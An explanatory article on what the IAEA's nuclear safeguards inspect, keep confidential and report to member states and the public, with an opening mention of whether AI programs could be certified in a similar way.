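# What the IAEA reports to member states, what it withholds, and whether AI programs could be certified the same way

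## What the IAEA checks and who may read the results

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is an organisation within the United Nations system that promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. These checks, called safeguards, are the inspections, measurements and evaluations the IAEA uses to establish whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Only IAEA staff see most of what its inspectors record. Other governments receive the agency's conclusions with some supporting detail, and the public receives them with less.

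Nearly everyone outside the IAEA therefore relies on its conclusions without being able to see the evidence. Some people have proposed a similar body for AI programs that would inspect them in confidence and share only its conclusions, so how far such conclusions can reassure a rival matters beyond nuclear energy too.

### Why a state lets inspectors in

A country can join the IAEA without accepting inspections. Under the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, it may apply safeguards to things it supplies itself or where states ask for them (IAEA, 2021). The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is what commits most countries to inspection. Under the NPT, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are nuclear-weapon states because each had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire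 nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards as a check on that promise.

States get something in return for accepting safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), parties keep their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commit to exchanging equipment, materials and know-how for it. But no party may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless the material comes under safeguards. States probably accept safeguards more because of this supply condition than because of the language about rights, since a country that wants a reactor usually has to buy the fuel from someone else.

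A clean result is also worth publicizing. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026), in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, reported that the United Arab Emirates had secured the IAEA's highest assurance for a fourth year.

Other states want the results because their own restraint depends on everybody else's. A government that has promised not to have nuclear weapons wants to know that its neighbour has kept the same promise, and few governments have the satellites or spies to find out alone. If it can't find out, it has a reason to keep open the option of building weapons itself. Safeguards therefore have to detect in time when a state moves material towards weapons and give credible assurance when it doesn't, as Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes. The IAEA usually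 has to show other governments some evidence when it raises an alarm, but when it gives assurance it mostly asks them to trust its stated conclusion.

### What the inspectors look for

"Nuclear material" here covers only natural and depleted uranium and thorium, which lawyers call source material, and plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233, which they call special fissionable material. It doesn't include equipment such as centrifuges.

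A state under full safeguards reports to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has of each kind, in what form, and at which plant. Anything it has reported is called "declared". Diversion means removing declared material from peaceful use, for example by replacing a can of plutonium with a dummy of the same weight. Undeclared material and activities are those the state should have reported but didn't, such as an enrichment plant hidden inside a mountain.

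Inspectors can catch a diversion by comparing a state's nuclear material with its records, but this check can't reveal a building missing from those records. Iraq exposed this limit in 1991, when, according to a timeline by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021), the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons program there after inspecting the country's declared material for years. In 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance. In 1995 the Board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct.

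The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures are for planning and allow for losses in manufacture, so a bomb could contain less. In a letter of July 2025, which the IAEA (2025) later summarised for its Board, it reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

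### What each agreement opens up

The agreements a state has signed determine how much the IAEA may see. The table gives counts for 2025, mostly from El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report based on the IAEA's published statement for that year.

| Agreement | States | What the IAEA may see |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | 182 | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities |
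| The same, with an additional protocol | 138 of the 182 | Also the rest of the fuel cycle, related research, and any building on a nuclear site |
| The same, with a small quantities protocol (revised text) | 86 of the 182, in June 2025 | A first report on all material, and inspections if the IAEA wants them; other procedures lapse |
| The same, with a small quantities protocol (original text) | 11 of the 182 | Next to nothing |
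| Voluntary offer agreement | 5 | Facilities that the IAEA picks from a list the state offers |
| Item-specific agreement | 3 | Only the material, plants and other items in the agreement |

Under a comprehensive agreement, the state runs a national accounting system, sends reports to the IAEA and admits its inspectors. The IAEA has a duty as well as a right to verify that no declared material goes to weapons. Liou writes in *Legally bound*, an explainer for the IAEA's own magazine, that the standard text dates from 1971 and that the first agreement to enter into force was Finland's, in 1972.

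The additional protocol was a response to problems in Iraq and North Korea, and the Board approved the model text in 1997. It lets inspectors visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium or plutonium after the material has gone. Inspectors may visit with 24 hours' notice, and sometimes with only two hours', according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Such visits made up only 183 of the 3,011 field verifications in 2018. A state with a comprehensive agreement must accept the full model text, while states with voluntary offer or item-specific agreements may choose which parts to accept.

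Small quantities protocols are an exception, which the IAEA introduced in the 1970s to spare countries with little or no nuclear material a pointless burden. The original text suspends both the state's first report and the IAEA's right to inspect, so the IAEA cannot confirm that the state has little or no material. The Board called this a weakness in 2005 and revised the text, but each state has to agree to the change, and some have taken two decades to do so. Saudi Arabia gave up its original protocol only in 2024. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for states that still have the original protocol.

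The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA inspections, and what they offer for inspection is civil. These inspections are still useful. Inspectors monitor large amounts of British plutonium, Liou notes, and it is more efficient to verify and seal a shipment where it starts than where it arrives. But each state writes the list of what can be inspected and may later remove material from it. In its yearly conclusion for these five states, the IAEA therefore reports that the material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities or that the state withdrew it as the agreement allows. The conclusion does not cover the American or Chinese weapons programs.

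Item-specific agreements are older than the NPT and remain in force in three countries that never joined it: India, Israel and Pakistan. (El Balad mentions only India and Pakistan, but the IAEA's own summary for 2024 includes Israel.) The IAEA has no mandate to check anything outside the listed items, and all three countries have, or are almost universally believed to have, nuclear weapons.

### How much inspecting goes on

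The IAEA says it carried out more than 3,000 field verifications in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states. A field verification can be an ordinary inspection, a visit under the additional protocol or a check that a plant matches its declared design. For 2025, El Balad reports nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 places in 190 states. The IAEA reached conclusions for 179 of those states, up from 175 the year before, largely because four more countries had updated their small quantities protocols.

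Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives figures from a video that the IAEA showed at a conference that November. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Xinhua gives the number of states as 191, while El Balad gives 190. The difference is probably North Korea, which has an agreement on paper but no inspectors in the country. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report by the Director General, also counts 191 states with agreements in force.

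The number of verifications has hardly grown since 2018, although the IAEA has more places to visit. It averages about two visits per place per year, but goes most often where a state could produce weapon material fastest from its present stock and plants. It relies on cameras and seals for much of the monitoring between visits.

### Staff, governors and members

The Secretariat, meaning the Director General (currently Rafael Grossi) and the staff, does all of this work and draws the conclusions. Its Department of Safeguards sends out the inspectors and assigns each state a small group of specialists, called the state evaluation group, to assess everything the IAEA knows about that state's nuclear program.

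The Board of Governors consists of 35 member states, represented by diplomats who answer to their governments. It approves safeguards agreements, receives the Secretariat's reports, and is the only IAEA body that can find a state in non-compliance and refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Secretariat staff know the most about a suspect program but cannot formally condemn it, so that decision falls to diplomats who know only what the Secretariat and their own intelligence services tell them.

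Member states that are not on the Board take part in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The IAEA also makes inspection agreements with countries that have never joined it or have left.

### One plant's plutonium, seen by four kinds of reader

A hypothetical country has a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. One of its plants makes reactor fuel from plutonium, and on 31 March the plant's store holds 412 kg of it, or about fifty significant quantities. The inspected state, the Secretariat, the member states and the public all have some interest in that number.

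The inspected state knows its nuclear material best. The plant's operator keeps a ledger listing each can's weight, isotopic composition and place on the shelf. The national authority checks the ledger and reports the stock to the IAEA, batch by batch.

The Secretariat receives the report and sends inspectors to test it. They count the cans, weigh some, measure the plutonium in a sample of them, and check the seals and camera footage. Suppose they estimate 411 kg, which differs from the declared figure by an amount well within the error of their instruments. The Secretariat now has both figures. It also has satellite images, information from third parties, and the evaluation group's internal assessment of the country as a whole, none of which the inspected state will see in full. The state, in turn, knows things that the Secretariat does not. The Secretariat's staff are legally required to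 keep what they have learned secret.

Member states don't see the 412 kg figure. They get the Safeguards Implementation Report, the Secretariat's annual account of safeguards in all states, which goes to the Board and is available in full only to IAEA members. A foreign ministry can look up the report's conclusion about the plant's country. The best result is the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material there, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities. If the evaluation group hasn't finished looking for undeclared activities, the conclusion covers declared material only. The report includes the plant's plutonium only in a combined total for all plants across dozens of countries, so readers can't work out how much is at that plant.

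The public can read the Safeguards Statement, the opening pages of the same report. For 2025, it gives the broader conclusion for 75 states in a single sentence. A year of weighing cans in the invented country appears there as one name among the 75.

Different rules would apply to the same figure in another country. If the plant were in France, the Secretariat would learn the figure through safeguards only if France had put the plant on its list and the IAEA had selected it. If the plant were in India, the agreement would have to name the plant or the material in it. If inspectors in the invented country had found 390 kg where the books recorded 412, with no good explanation, the Director General could write to the Board about that country by name, and the letter might well give the amounts in kilograms.

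An inspected state can publish what it likes. In the late 1990s, nine countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, agreed to publish their national holdings of civil plutonium every year. They send the figures to the IAEA, which circulates them. Because Japan has a comprehensive agreement, the Secretariat has had more detailed figures for each Japanese plant all along, but it may not release them on its own. For the United Kingdom, it has such figures only for the plants it selected from the British list.

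## The rules that bind the IAEA to secrecy

The Secretariat can't publish Japan's plutonium figures plant by plant because the IAEA's agreement with Japan forbids it. States wrote the first secrecy rule into the Statute in the 1950s and added more whenever they were about to show inspectors more. They did this in the 1960s when the IAEA drew up its inspection rules, around 1970 when the NPT put whole nuclear industries under safeguards, and in the 1990s when the additional protocol gave inspectors access to places with no nuclear material.

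### What the Statute asks of the staff

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute bars the Director General and all staff, including guards, from taking instructions from any government. It also bars them, "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. Early IAEA staff regulations required them to swear to work with "loyalty, discretion and conscience".

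The phrase about responsibilities matters because one of those responsibilities is to report non-compliance, so states were never promised unconditional secrecy. Under Article XII.C, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board then finds the state in non-compliance, it must tell all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. An inspector should therefore tell the Director General about missing plutonium, but would break the Statute by telling a newspaper.

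The Statute doesn't define "confidential", but the safeguards rules that the IAEA drew up in the 1960s limited who could receive a state's confidential information. Staff could share it only with the Director General and with colleagues whom the Director General had authorised to receive it because they needed it for their safeguards duties. This need-to-know principle still governs access inside the Secretariat.

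### The ban in paragraph 5

Most of the IAEA's secrecy today comes from paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. (INFCIRC stands for "information circular", a type of numbered IAEA document.) States copy the model closely. For example, the paragraph is Article 5 of Iran's agreement.

The paragraph first requires the IAEA to do all it can to keep companies' secrets, and anything else it learns in confidence, from getting out. It then goes much further and forbids the IAEA to "publish or communicate to any State, organization or person any information" that it obtains in carrying out the agreement. The ban covers information that isn't secret, so it applies to an inspector's note about the color of a storeroom door as well as to a centrifuge drawing.

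The ban has two exceptions. The IAEA may give "specific information" about safeguards in a state to the Board, and to staff who need it for their duties, but only to the extent necessary to meet its responsibilities under the agreement. It doesn't need the state's consent to report to the Board. The IAEA may also publish "summarized information" on the nuclear material under safeguards, but only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

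The rule bars the IAEA from telling any state anything, but the first exception covers the 35 states on the Board, and one of them may be a country's worst enemy. The rule also assigns no one to judge what is "necessary", does not mention IAEA members outside the Board, and has no expiry date.

Other paragraphs limit what the IAEA collects. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can refuse a particular inspector, in which case the IAEA must propose someone else. One procedure covers a state that takes nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. The state tells the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the material, but the arrangement must not involve any classified knowledge of the military use.

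Judging by the wording, the drafters worried most about business. Both the 1960s rules and the 1971 model list commercial and industrial secrets first, and neither mentions military secrets by name. The worry made sense at the time, because the NPT obliged a West German or Japanese company to let international inspectors into its plants but placed no such obligation on its American competitor. If an inspector took home a good idea about fuel fabrication, the company could have lost a commercial advantage because its government had promised not to build bombs.

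### Why states wanted more in the 1990s

A committee open to all members negotiated the additional protocol in 1996 and 1997, and its minutes are a fuller record of what states wanted. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck reviewed the minutes for Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (2010).

The Secretariat's first draft had no article on confidentiality because paragraph 5 already covered the subject. States wouldn't accept that, although Spain told the committee that there had never been a problem, and Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no breach. The delegates were worried about the amount of information the protocol would require. States would have to describe every building on a nuclear site, their exports of specialised equipment, their ten-year plans, and research that involved no nuclear material. Japan pointed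 out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality and asked for something comparable.

Some of the proposals were tough. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Spain wanted the protocol to set out the IAEA's responsibility if it failed to keep a secret, and South Korea suggested a small independent commission of states to check that inspectors followed the rules. Brazil argued that the IAEA should get less information because an inspector who revealed secrets after leaving the agency would be hard to prosecute.

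The Secretariat agreed that the article needed more detail but didn't want procedures fixed in a treaty, because it would have to keep updating them. Article 15 of the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) mostly reflects this preference. It obliges the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules on how staff handle confidential information, their conditions of employment, and what happens after an actual or alleged breach. The Board approves the regime and reviews it from time to time. The article doesn't include the German, Spanish and South Korean ideas.

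Two Board papers set out the IAEA's secrecy rules. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), the Board generally endorsed the first in March 1997 but wanted it strengthened with help from outside experts. A second paper followed that November.

Iran later quoted parts of both papers in a long letter of complaint, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). A state may ask the Secretariat to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the Secretariat may not then declassify it without that state's consent. An inspected state therefore has some control over a document's classification as well as its contents.

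Board papers carry different and much vaguer markings, "restricted distribution" and "for official use only". In a 1996 paper, the Secretariat admitted to the Board that nobody had ever defined them. McIntosh and Burr published the admission in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* in April 2015, after someone outside the IAEA gave them the 1996 paper.

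The Secretariat also withholds some information from the people who analyse its samples. In the 1990s it began taking environmental samples at enrichment plants and at hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material. By mid-1997 it had samples from 39 hot cells in 26 states. Internal guidelines keep each sample anonymous during analysis. Laboratory staff who don't know which country a sample came from can't leak its result or skew it in anyone's favour.

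### Things inspectors see but can't take away

The model agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, rather than hand it over and rely on inspectors' discretion. Inspectors read the drawings there and can return to examine them again.

A 1980 rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency*, lets American companies use a version of this. The company identifies the document, or the part of it, that it doesn't want sent to the IAEA and gives its reasons. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA. If it agrees to the request, it names a place where the IAEA can examine the document. The NRC can also withhold certain information from the IAEA entirely where US agreements permit it. Under the model comprehensive agreement,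 however, design information must remain open to examination.

A state can also protect a single manufacturing step by asking the IAEA to draw an accounting boundary tightly around it. Inspectors can then measure what enters and leaves without studying what happens inside.

These arrangements suited declared plants, where both sides knew in advance what inspectors would visit. The additional protocol sent inspectors to many more places at a day's notice, and states wanted a general right to shield sensitive items and information. Article 7 gives them this right, called managed access. At a state's request, it and the IAEA arrange a visit so that inspectors don't learn information that would help someone else build weapons, details of how guards and barriers protect a site, or commercial secrets. In a centrifuge workshop, for example, the state might cover the rotors and ban photographs, but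 let inspectors walk the whole floor and wipe surfaces for uranium traces. A state can also ask for managed access on safety grounds.

The committee debated at length which reasons could justify managed access. Germany, which had agreed with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands in the late 1950s to keep centrifuge technology secret, considered that agreement one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever. It wanted managed access to be compulsory and to cover anything classified. The Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it liked. Australia first proposed "national security" as a ground but later opposed the phrase as open to too many interpretations. The United States, citing its own inspections with the former Soviet Union, argued that managed access could protect secrets and still give the other side the assurance it needed, as long as it did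 not apply to everything. The final text leaves out both "classified" and "national security".

The state decides which items count as commercially sensitive, for example, but managed access may not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Greece wanted to add words to make clear that the IAEA decides what is necessary. The chairman replied that everyone already understood this and left the words out. Rosenthal and colleagues take the record as settling the point, and they're probably right, but a state that wants to obstruct a visit can still point out that this isn't written in the article.

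### What the inspected state hears back

The inspected state has a right to some of the results. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA reports to the state on the results of inspections and the conclusions it draws from them. Under the additional protocol, the IAEA must also inform the state of each activity within 60 days. If it has raised a question or an inconsistency, it must give the state the result within 30 days of reaching it. It reports its conclusions once a year.

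During the talks, Argentina also asked for the analysis behind the conclusions, but the final text doesn't include it. The Secretariat explained that it didn't normally report detailed inspection results, even to the state concerned, unless it had found a discrepancy or some other problem. It was more open about environmental sampling, at least at first. For each plant's first round of samples, the Secretariat prepared a report with the measurements, a comparison with what the state had declared, and any inconsistencies, and then discussed it with the state.

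A government with a clean record therefore learns that it passed, but little about how the Secretariat reached that view. If it wants to prove its good behaviour to a sceptical neighbour, it can share its own records but not the IAEA's reasoning, which it doesn't have.

### What happens to staff who talk

Members of the Secretariat may not pass on unpublished information that they know through their position, except in the course of their duties or with the Director General's permission. This restriction continues after their employment ends. When they leave, they must affirm that they have no confidential safeguards documents, and they promise never to reveal or profit from what they know.

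The penalties are much less clear than the duties. The IAEA can dismiss a current employee but not a retired one. In 1996 the Secretariat told the committee that it was looking at penalty clauses like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Article 15 only requires the IAEA to have procedures for breaches and leaves their content to the Secretariat and the Board. A state that suffers damage has a claim against the IAEA itself, and the two must settle it under international law. The state would have to show what harm the leak did, and a government whose secret was valuable would be reluctant to explain why in public.

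In its 2021 letter, Iran accused Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, of violating confidentiality after he left, and wanted the IAEA to investigate. Iran didn't specify what he had allegedly revealed, so the charge can't be assessed from the letter alone.

### Iran's complaint that the Board learns too much

Iran's main grievance in the letter, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954, was the Director General's reports to the Board about its nuclear program. Former staff were a side issue. Iran had complained about the reports as early as September 2005, when it asked the IAEA to bear in mind the threat of armed attack on its facilities. In October 2021 an Iranian spokesman repeated the complaint to IRNA (2021), the state news agency.

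Iran objected to the detail in the reports, which gave some quantities of nuclear material to the gram and described how Iran built and ran its plants. It also objected to their circulation. The Secretariat distributes them through GovAtom, a member-government website with more than 1,000 users, and Iran said some of those users had already left their countries' missions. Journalists often had the reports before the Board met. Iran's third objection was that the Board kept voting to publish the reports without asking it.

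Paragraph 5 doesn't help Iran much on the question of detail. It allows the IAEA to give the Board "specific" information, and the word "summarized" applies only to publication. Iran relied on the limit "to the extent necessary", which is fair, but the Board needs a lot of detail. It may have to decide whether the IAEA can still verify that a state has diverted nothing, or whether to demand urgent action from that state. Diplomats can't make those decisions responsibly if they are told only that there is "some" material or "a concerning amount". A figure in grams does look excessively precise next to a significant quantity of 25 kg, but a few grams can matter a great deal if they come from a process the state wasn't supposed to be running.

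Iran also quoted Article VII.F of the Statute, but replaced the words "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency" with an ellipsis. Those words allow staff to report to the Board.

Its argument about circulation is stronger. Paragraph 5 allows the IAEA to inform the Board and the staff who need to know, and otherwise forbids it to tell "any State". Yet all members get the reports, including those not on the Board. McIntosh and Burr describe how the Board's rules changed over the years to let other members see more and participate more. That explains the practice but doesn't really reconcile it with the agreement. The Statute requires the Board to inform all members when it finds a state in non-compliance, but this can't justify sending them every routine report on every state.

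Iran's case is strongest on publication. The model agreement requires the consent of the states directly concerned even for a summary, and a detailed report is harder to justify than a summary. According to the letter, a further document between Iran and the IAEA lets the agency publish a list of facilities and the amounts and types of material in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this unit is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg enriched to 60% and 900 kg enriched to 20% both come out as 36 effective kilograms. A reader given only that total couldn't tell which of the two Iran had, which matters for judging how close it was to a weapon.

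One reply is that the reports of those years also covered Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, which go beyond its safeguards agreement. The passages Iran quoted from the deal require the IAEA to take precautions and follow its own rules on protecting information, but they don't mention Iranian consent. A more practical reply is that publication often reveals little new by the time the Board votes. For example, the Secretariat's report on Iran of 19 February 2015 leaked to the media before the Board released it in March at a member state's request. But a leak doesn't create a legal right to publish.

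Under the model agreement, either the state or the IAEA can take a dispute about what the agreement means to three arbitrators, unless the dispute is about a Board finding that the IAEA can't verify non-diversion. In its thirteen requests, Iran asked for meetings, "confidential" stamps, a say over publication, and a confidentiality commission like the one at the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban. It did not ask for arbitration. South Korea had suggested a similar commission in 1996. The Board has continued to publish reports. For example, a stamp on an IAEA (2025) report on Iran shows that the Board lifted the restriction on it on 5 March 2025.

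### Historians' complaint that the archive reveals too little

Researchers, by contrast, complain that the IAEA discloses too little. McIntosh and Burr concluded in 2015 that it had no comprehensive disclosure policy, no formal system for requesting records, and no public standards for declassifying even very old ones.

In February 1996 the IAEA Secretariat proposed releasing most Board documents two years after their year of issue. The exceptions were the Safeguards Implementation Report, papers from closed sessions, documents with a legal obstacle to release, and anything else the Board chose to withhold. The Board adopted a policy along these lines but kept the policy itself secret. Nearly two decades later it had released very little apart from reports on Iran, and the minutes of its meetings were still closed back to the 1950s.

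Copies of these Board records were often open to the public in the British and American national archives, Anna Weichselbraun noted in *Increasing Transparency at the IAEA Archives*, a brief for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The IAEA sends its Board papers to all member governments and can't control what they do with them. Files that never left the Secretariat are harder to find elsewhere, and the safeguards department's records, dating back to the 1960s, were closed entirely.

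One inspection report that did get out gives an idea of what the closed files contain. It describes a July 1975 visit to Taiwan's research reactor, and its text survives in an American embassy telegram. The IAEA's cameras had failed, so inspectors took extensive radiation measurements of the spent fuel to check that the operators had used it as they claimed. The IAEA replaced the cameras with closed-circuit television. It's hard to see whom this information could hurt now, and outsiders would need to know how inspectors coped with broken equipment to judge how good the inspections were.

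People who had worked with the IAEA gave McIntosh and Burr several explanations for the secrecy, including a cautious Secretariat, too few staff, and a fear that readers would misunderstand technical material. Member states can also ask the IAEA to keep information about them confidential. The historian Jacob Hamblin thought this last reason was the decisive one. By his account, the IAEA releases a document only if every country mentioned in it agrees, which in practice never happens.

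Some of this has changed since 2015, when unclassified historical records opened after 30 years. According to the IAEA's *Official information on access and services*, they now open after 20 years, and classified records go through a declassification process. Weichselbraun had recommended the 20-year wait. Anyone can search the IAEA's *Archives Catalogue* online. It also accepts declassification requests and offers Board documents on request once the Board has lifted the restriction.

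This is a real improvement for ordinary administrative records, but much less of one for safeguards files. The public catalogue summarizes classified records only by series, so a researcher has to request a particular inspection report without knowing whether it exists. Staff review every file before a reader sees it. Classified records also don't open after a fixed number of years, and if a state asked the Secretariat to classify a document as safeguards confidential, that state has to agree before anyone else can read it.

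## How inspection data become a conclusion about a state

The IAEA Secretariat keeps its file on each state confidential, but it has told governments a fair amount about how it analyzes these files. Its longest explanation is the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a restricted report that later appeared online. The Secretariat wrote it because member states had complained that they couldn't follow its methods.

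The IAEA draws its conclusion about a state from three kinds of information: what the state reports, what IAEA staff find through their own work, and what comes from other sources, such as trade journals and tips from other governments. Most of the information comes from the state and the inspectors.

### The state's own figures

The state first sends the IAEA design information for each plant, describing the equipment, the layout and the route that nuclear material takes through the building. It then reports changes in stock, lists the items physically present when the operator takes inventory, and draws up a balance for the period. States with comprehensive or voluntary offer agreements together send around 700,000 accounting entries a year.

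Staff in Vienna check whether the figures agree with each other and with what other states have reported. If one country reports shipping fifty drums of uranium, another should report receiving them. Two countries that share a research project should both declare it. Staff also compare reported stocks of depleted uranium with the IAEA's directory of radiotherapy centres, because some hospital equipment uses the metal as shielding. A state that forgot to report this shielding will probably just correct its report.

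A careful cheat would keep the paperwork consistent, however, so inspectors also check the plant.

### What inspectors measure

Inspectors count, weigh and measure containers, and compare the building with its declared design, looking for things like a pipe that the drawings don't show. They also send small samples to a laboratory. Staff in Vienna later check the used seals for signs that anyone opened a container, and review the camera pictures and the data that some instruments transmit directly.

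Measuring everything would take too long, so inspectors test enough items to have a set chance of catching a diversion. The IAEA gives the standard levels as 90%, 50% and 20%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. Suppose a store holds 100 cans of plutonium, and a thief would have to replace ten of them with dummies to get a significant quantity. Inspectors who test 20 cans at random have about a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy. If they test seven, the chance is a little over 50%. (Both figures assume that they recognise a dummy when they test it.)

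Inspectors also have to visit often enough to meet the IAEA's goals for detecting diverted material. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, because a state could turn either into a weapon quickly. It is three months for material still inside spent fuel and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

### Why a plant's books never quite balance

Sealed cans are the easy case. In a plant that dissolves plutonium, purifies it and turns it into powder, nobody can count it, so inspectors depend on the accounts. The gap in those accounts is "material unaccounted for":

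**material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

An imaginary plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,940 kg and ends with 530 kg. That leaves 500 + 8,000 − 7,940 − 530 = 30 kg unaccounted for, or nearly four significant quantities.

The gap may not mean that anyone took plutonium. Some sticks to the pipes, some leaves in the waste, and every measurement is slightly off. If the combined measurement uncertainty is 1% of what the plant handles, one standard deviation is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody took anything, the gap would exceed 80 kg in one direction or the other about one year in three.

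Accounts this imprecise would probably miss the theft of 8 kg, enough for one bomb. Suppose the Secretariat raised an alarm only when the gap exceeded 132 kg, a threshold that would produce a false alarm one year in twenty at a plant where nothing had been stolen. A theft of 8 kg would increase the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 260 kg before the accounts alone gave a 95% chance of detection.

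Closing the books every month instead of once a year can reduce the uncertainty. The plant handles about 670 kg a month, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel out, and the uncertainty over the year is about 23 kg instead of 80. But if a scale always reads slightly low, its errors add up month after month. IAEA statisticians therefore try to separate random errors from systematic ones. According to ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research, the statisticians have a database of more than 30 years of inspection measurements, each paired with the value that the state declared.

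The paired values also help detect false bookkeeping. An operator could hide a theft by overstating shipments or closing stock enough to bring the gap to zero. The declared values would then tend to be higher than the inspectors' own, a pattern that enough measurements would reveal.

The other measures have to make up for what the accounts can't detect. Design checks establish which ways out of the building exist, and cameras and seals cover them. A camera can show, for example, that nobody moved a cask through the only door wide enough for one. The Secretariat can therefore reasonably find "no indication of diversion" at such a plant even though nobody has located every kilogram. The finding usually means that the gap in the accounts is within the expected error, the operator's figures agree with the inspectors', the seals and pictures look normal, and nothing else known about the state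 suggests that it is using diverted plutonium.

The model agreement requires a technical conclusion for each accounting area, stating the amount of material unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy. The IAEA sends this conclusion to the inspected state. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020) distinguishes these technical conclusions from the ones in the annual Safeguards Statement, which use the same words whether the uncertainty at a plant was 80 grams or 80 kg.

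### Satellite images, journals and tips

The Secretariat looks for plants that the state never declared by buying satellite images and searching scientific papers, patents, trade data and company websites. Other governments send it information, sometimes including intelligence. As of 2014, this information included roughly 150 reports a year of nuclear-related purchase requests that suppliers had refused.

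The IAEA describes information from third parties as a very small part of what it has. Some of it was accurate, and some turned out not to be credible. But a few tips can have a very large effect. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center notes that intelligence played an important part in exposing every case of non-compliance up to the time the analysis was written.

When a finding doesn't match a state's declaration, staff first look for an innocent explanation. An enriched uranium particle in a sample from a site where the state declared none could come from a mislabelled bag, a laboratory error or contamination. If they rule these out, they write to the state to ask for an explanation. They would also write if a satellite image showed a building missing from the declared site map, or if scientists published experiments with material that the state had never reported. If the letter doesn't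 settle the question, the IAEA can follow up with an inspection or with "complementary access", a visit under the additional protocol.

The Secretariat says it resolves most of these cases with the state. If credible signs of weapons work appear in a country with a comprehensive agreement, the Secretariat pursues them and informs the Board.

### Who decides what it all means

A country officer leads the state evaluation group, which includes specialists in, for example, the kind of fuel plants the country runs. The group combines all the information on the country, looks for contradictions in it, decides what to follow up, plans the next year's inspections, and writes a state evaluation report with a proposed conclusion.

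Colleagues in the same division review the report before the division's director approves it. A committee of the safeguards department then reviews it and recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports to the Board. A separate section of the department checks the quality of the evaluations.

The review is extensive, but everyone who does it works for the Secretariat. They can catch a weak argument or a missing measurement, but they're less likely to notice a way of thinking that the whole department shares. The Belfer Center analysis suggests having a small group of trusted experts examine how the Secretariat reached decisions in particular cases and report to the Director General. Its author believes a similar group existed in the 1980s.

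### What it takes to get the broader conclusion

For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the best available conclusion is that its declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This can sound more reassuring than it is, because it doesn't cover anything the state failed to declare. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been an undeclared reactor, and in 2019 Syria still wasn't answering the agency's questions about it. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) nevertheless concluded that Syria's declared material had remained in peaceful activities.

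The broader conclusion covers all nuclear material in a state, and the Secretariat draws it only when several conditions are met:

- The state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force.
- The Secretariat has completed an evaluation of everything it knows about the state's nuclear program and found no sign that declared material has gone missing.
- Inspectors have made whatever complementary access visits were necessary.
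- The Secretariat has addressed every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency.
- It has found no indication that "in its judgement" would raise a proliferation concern.

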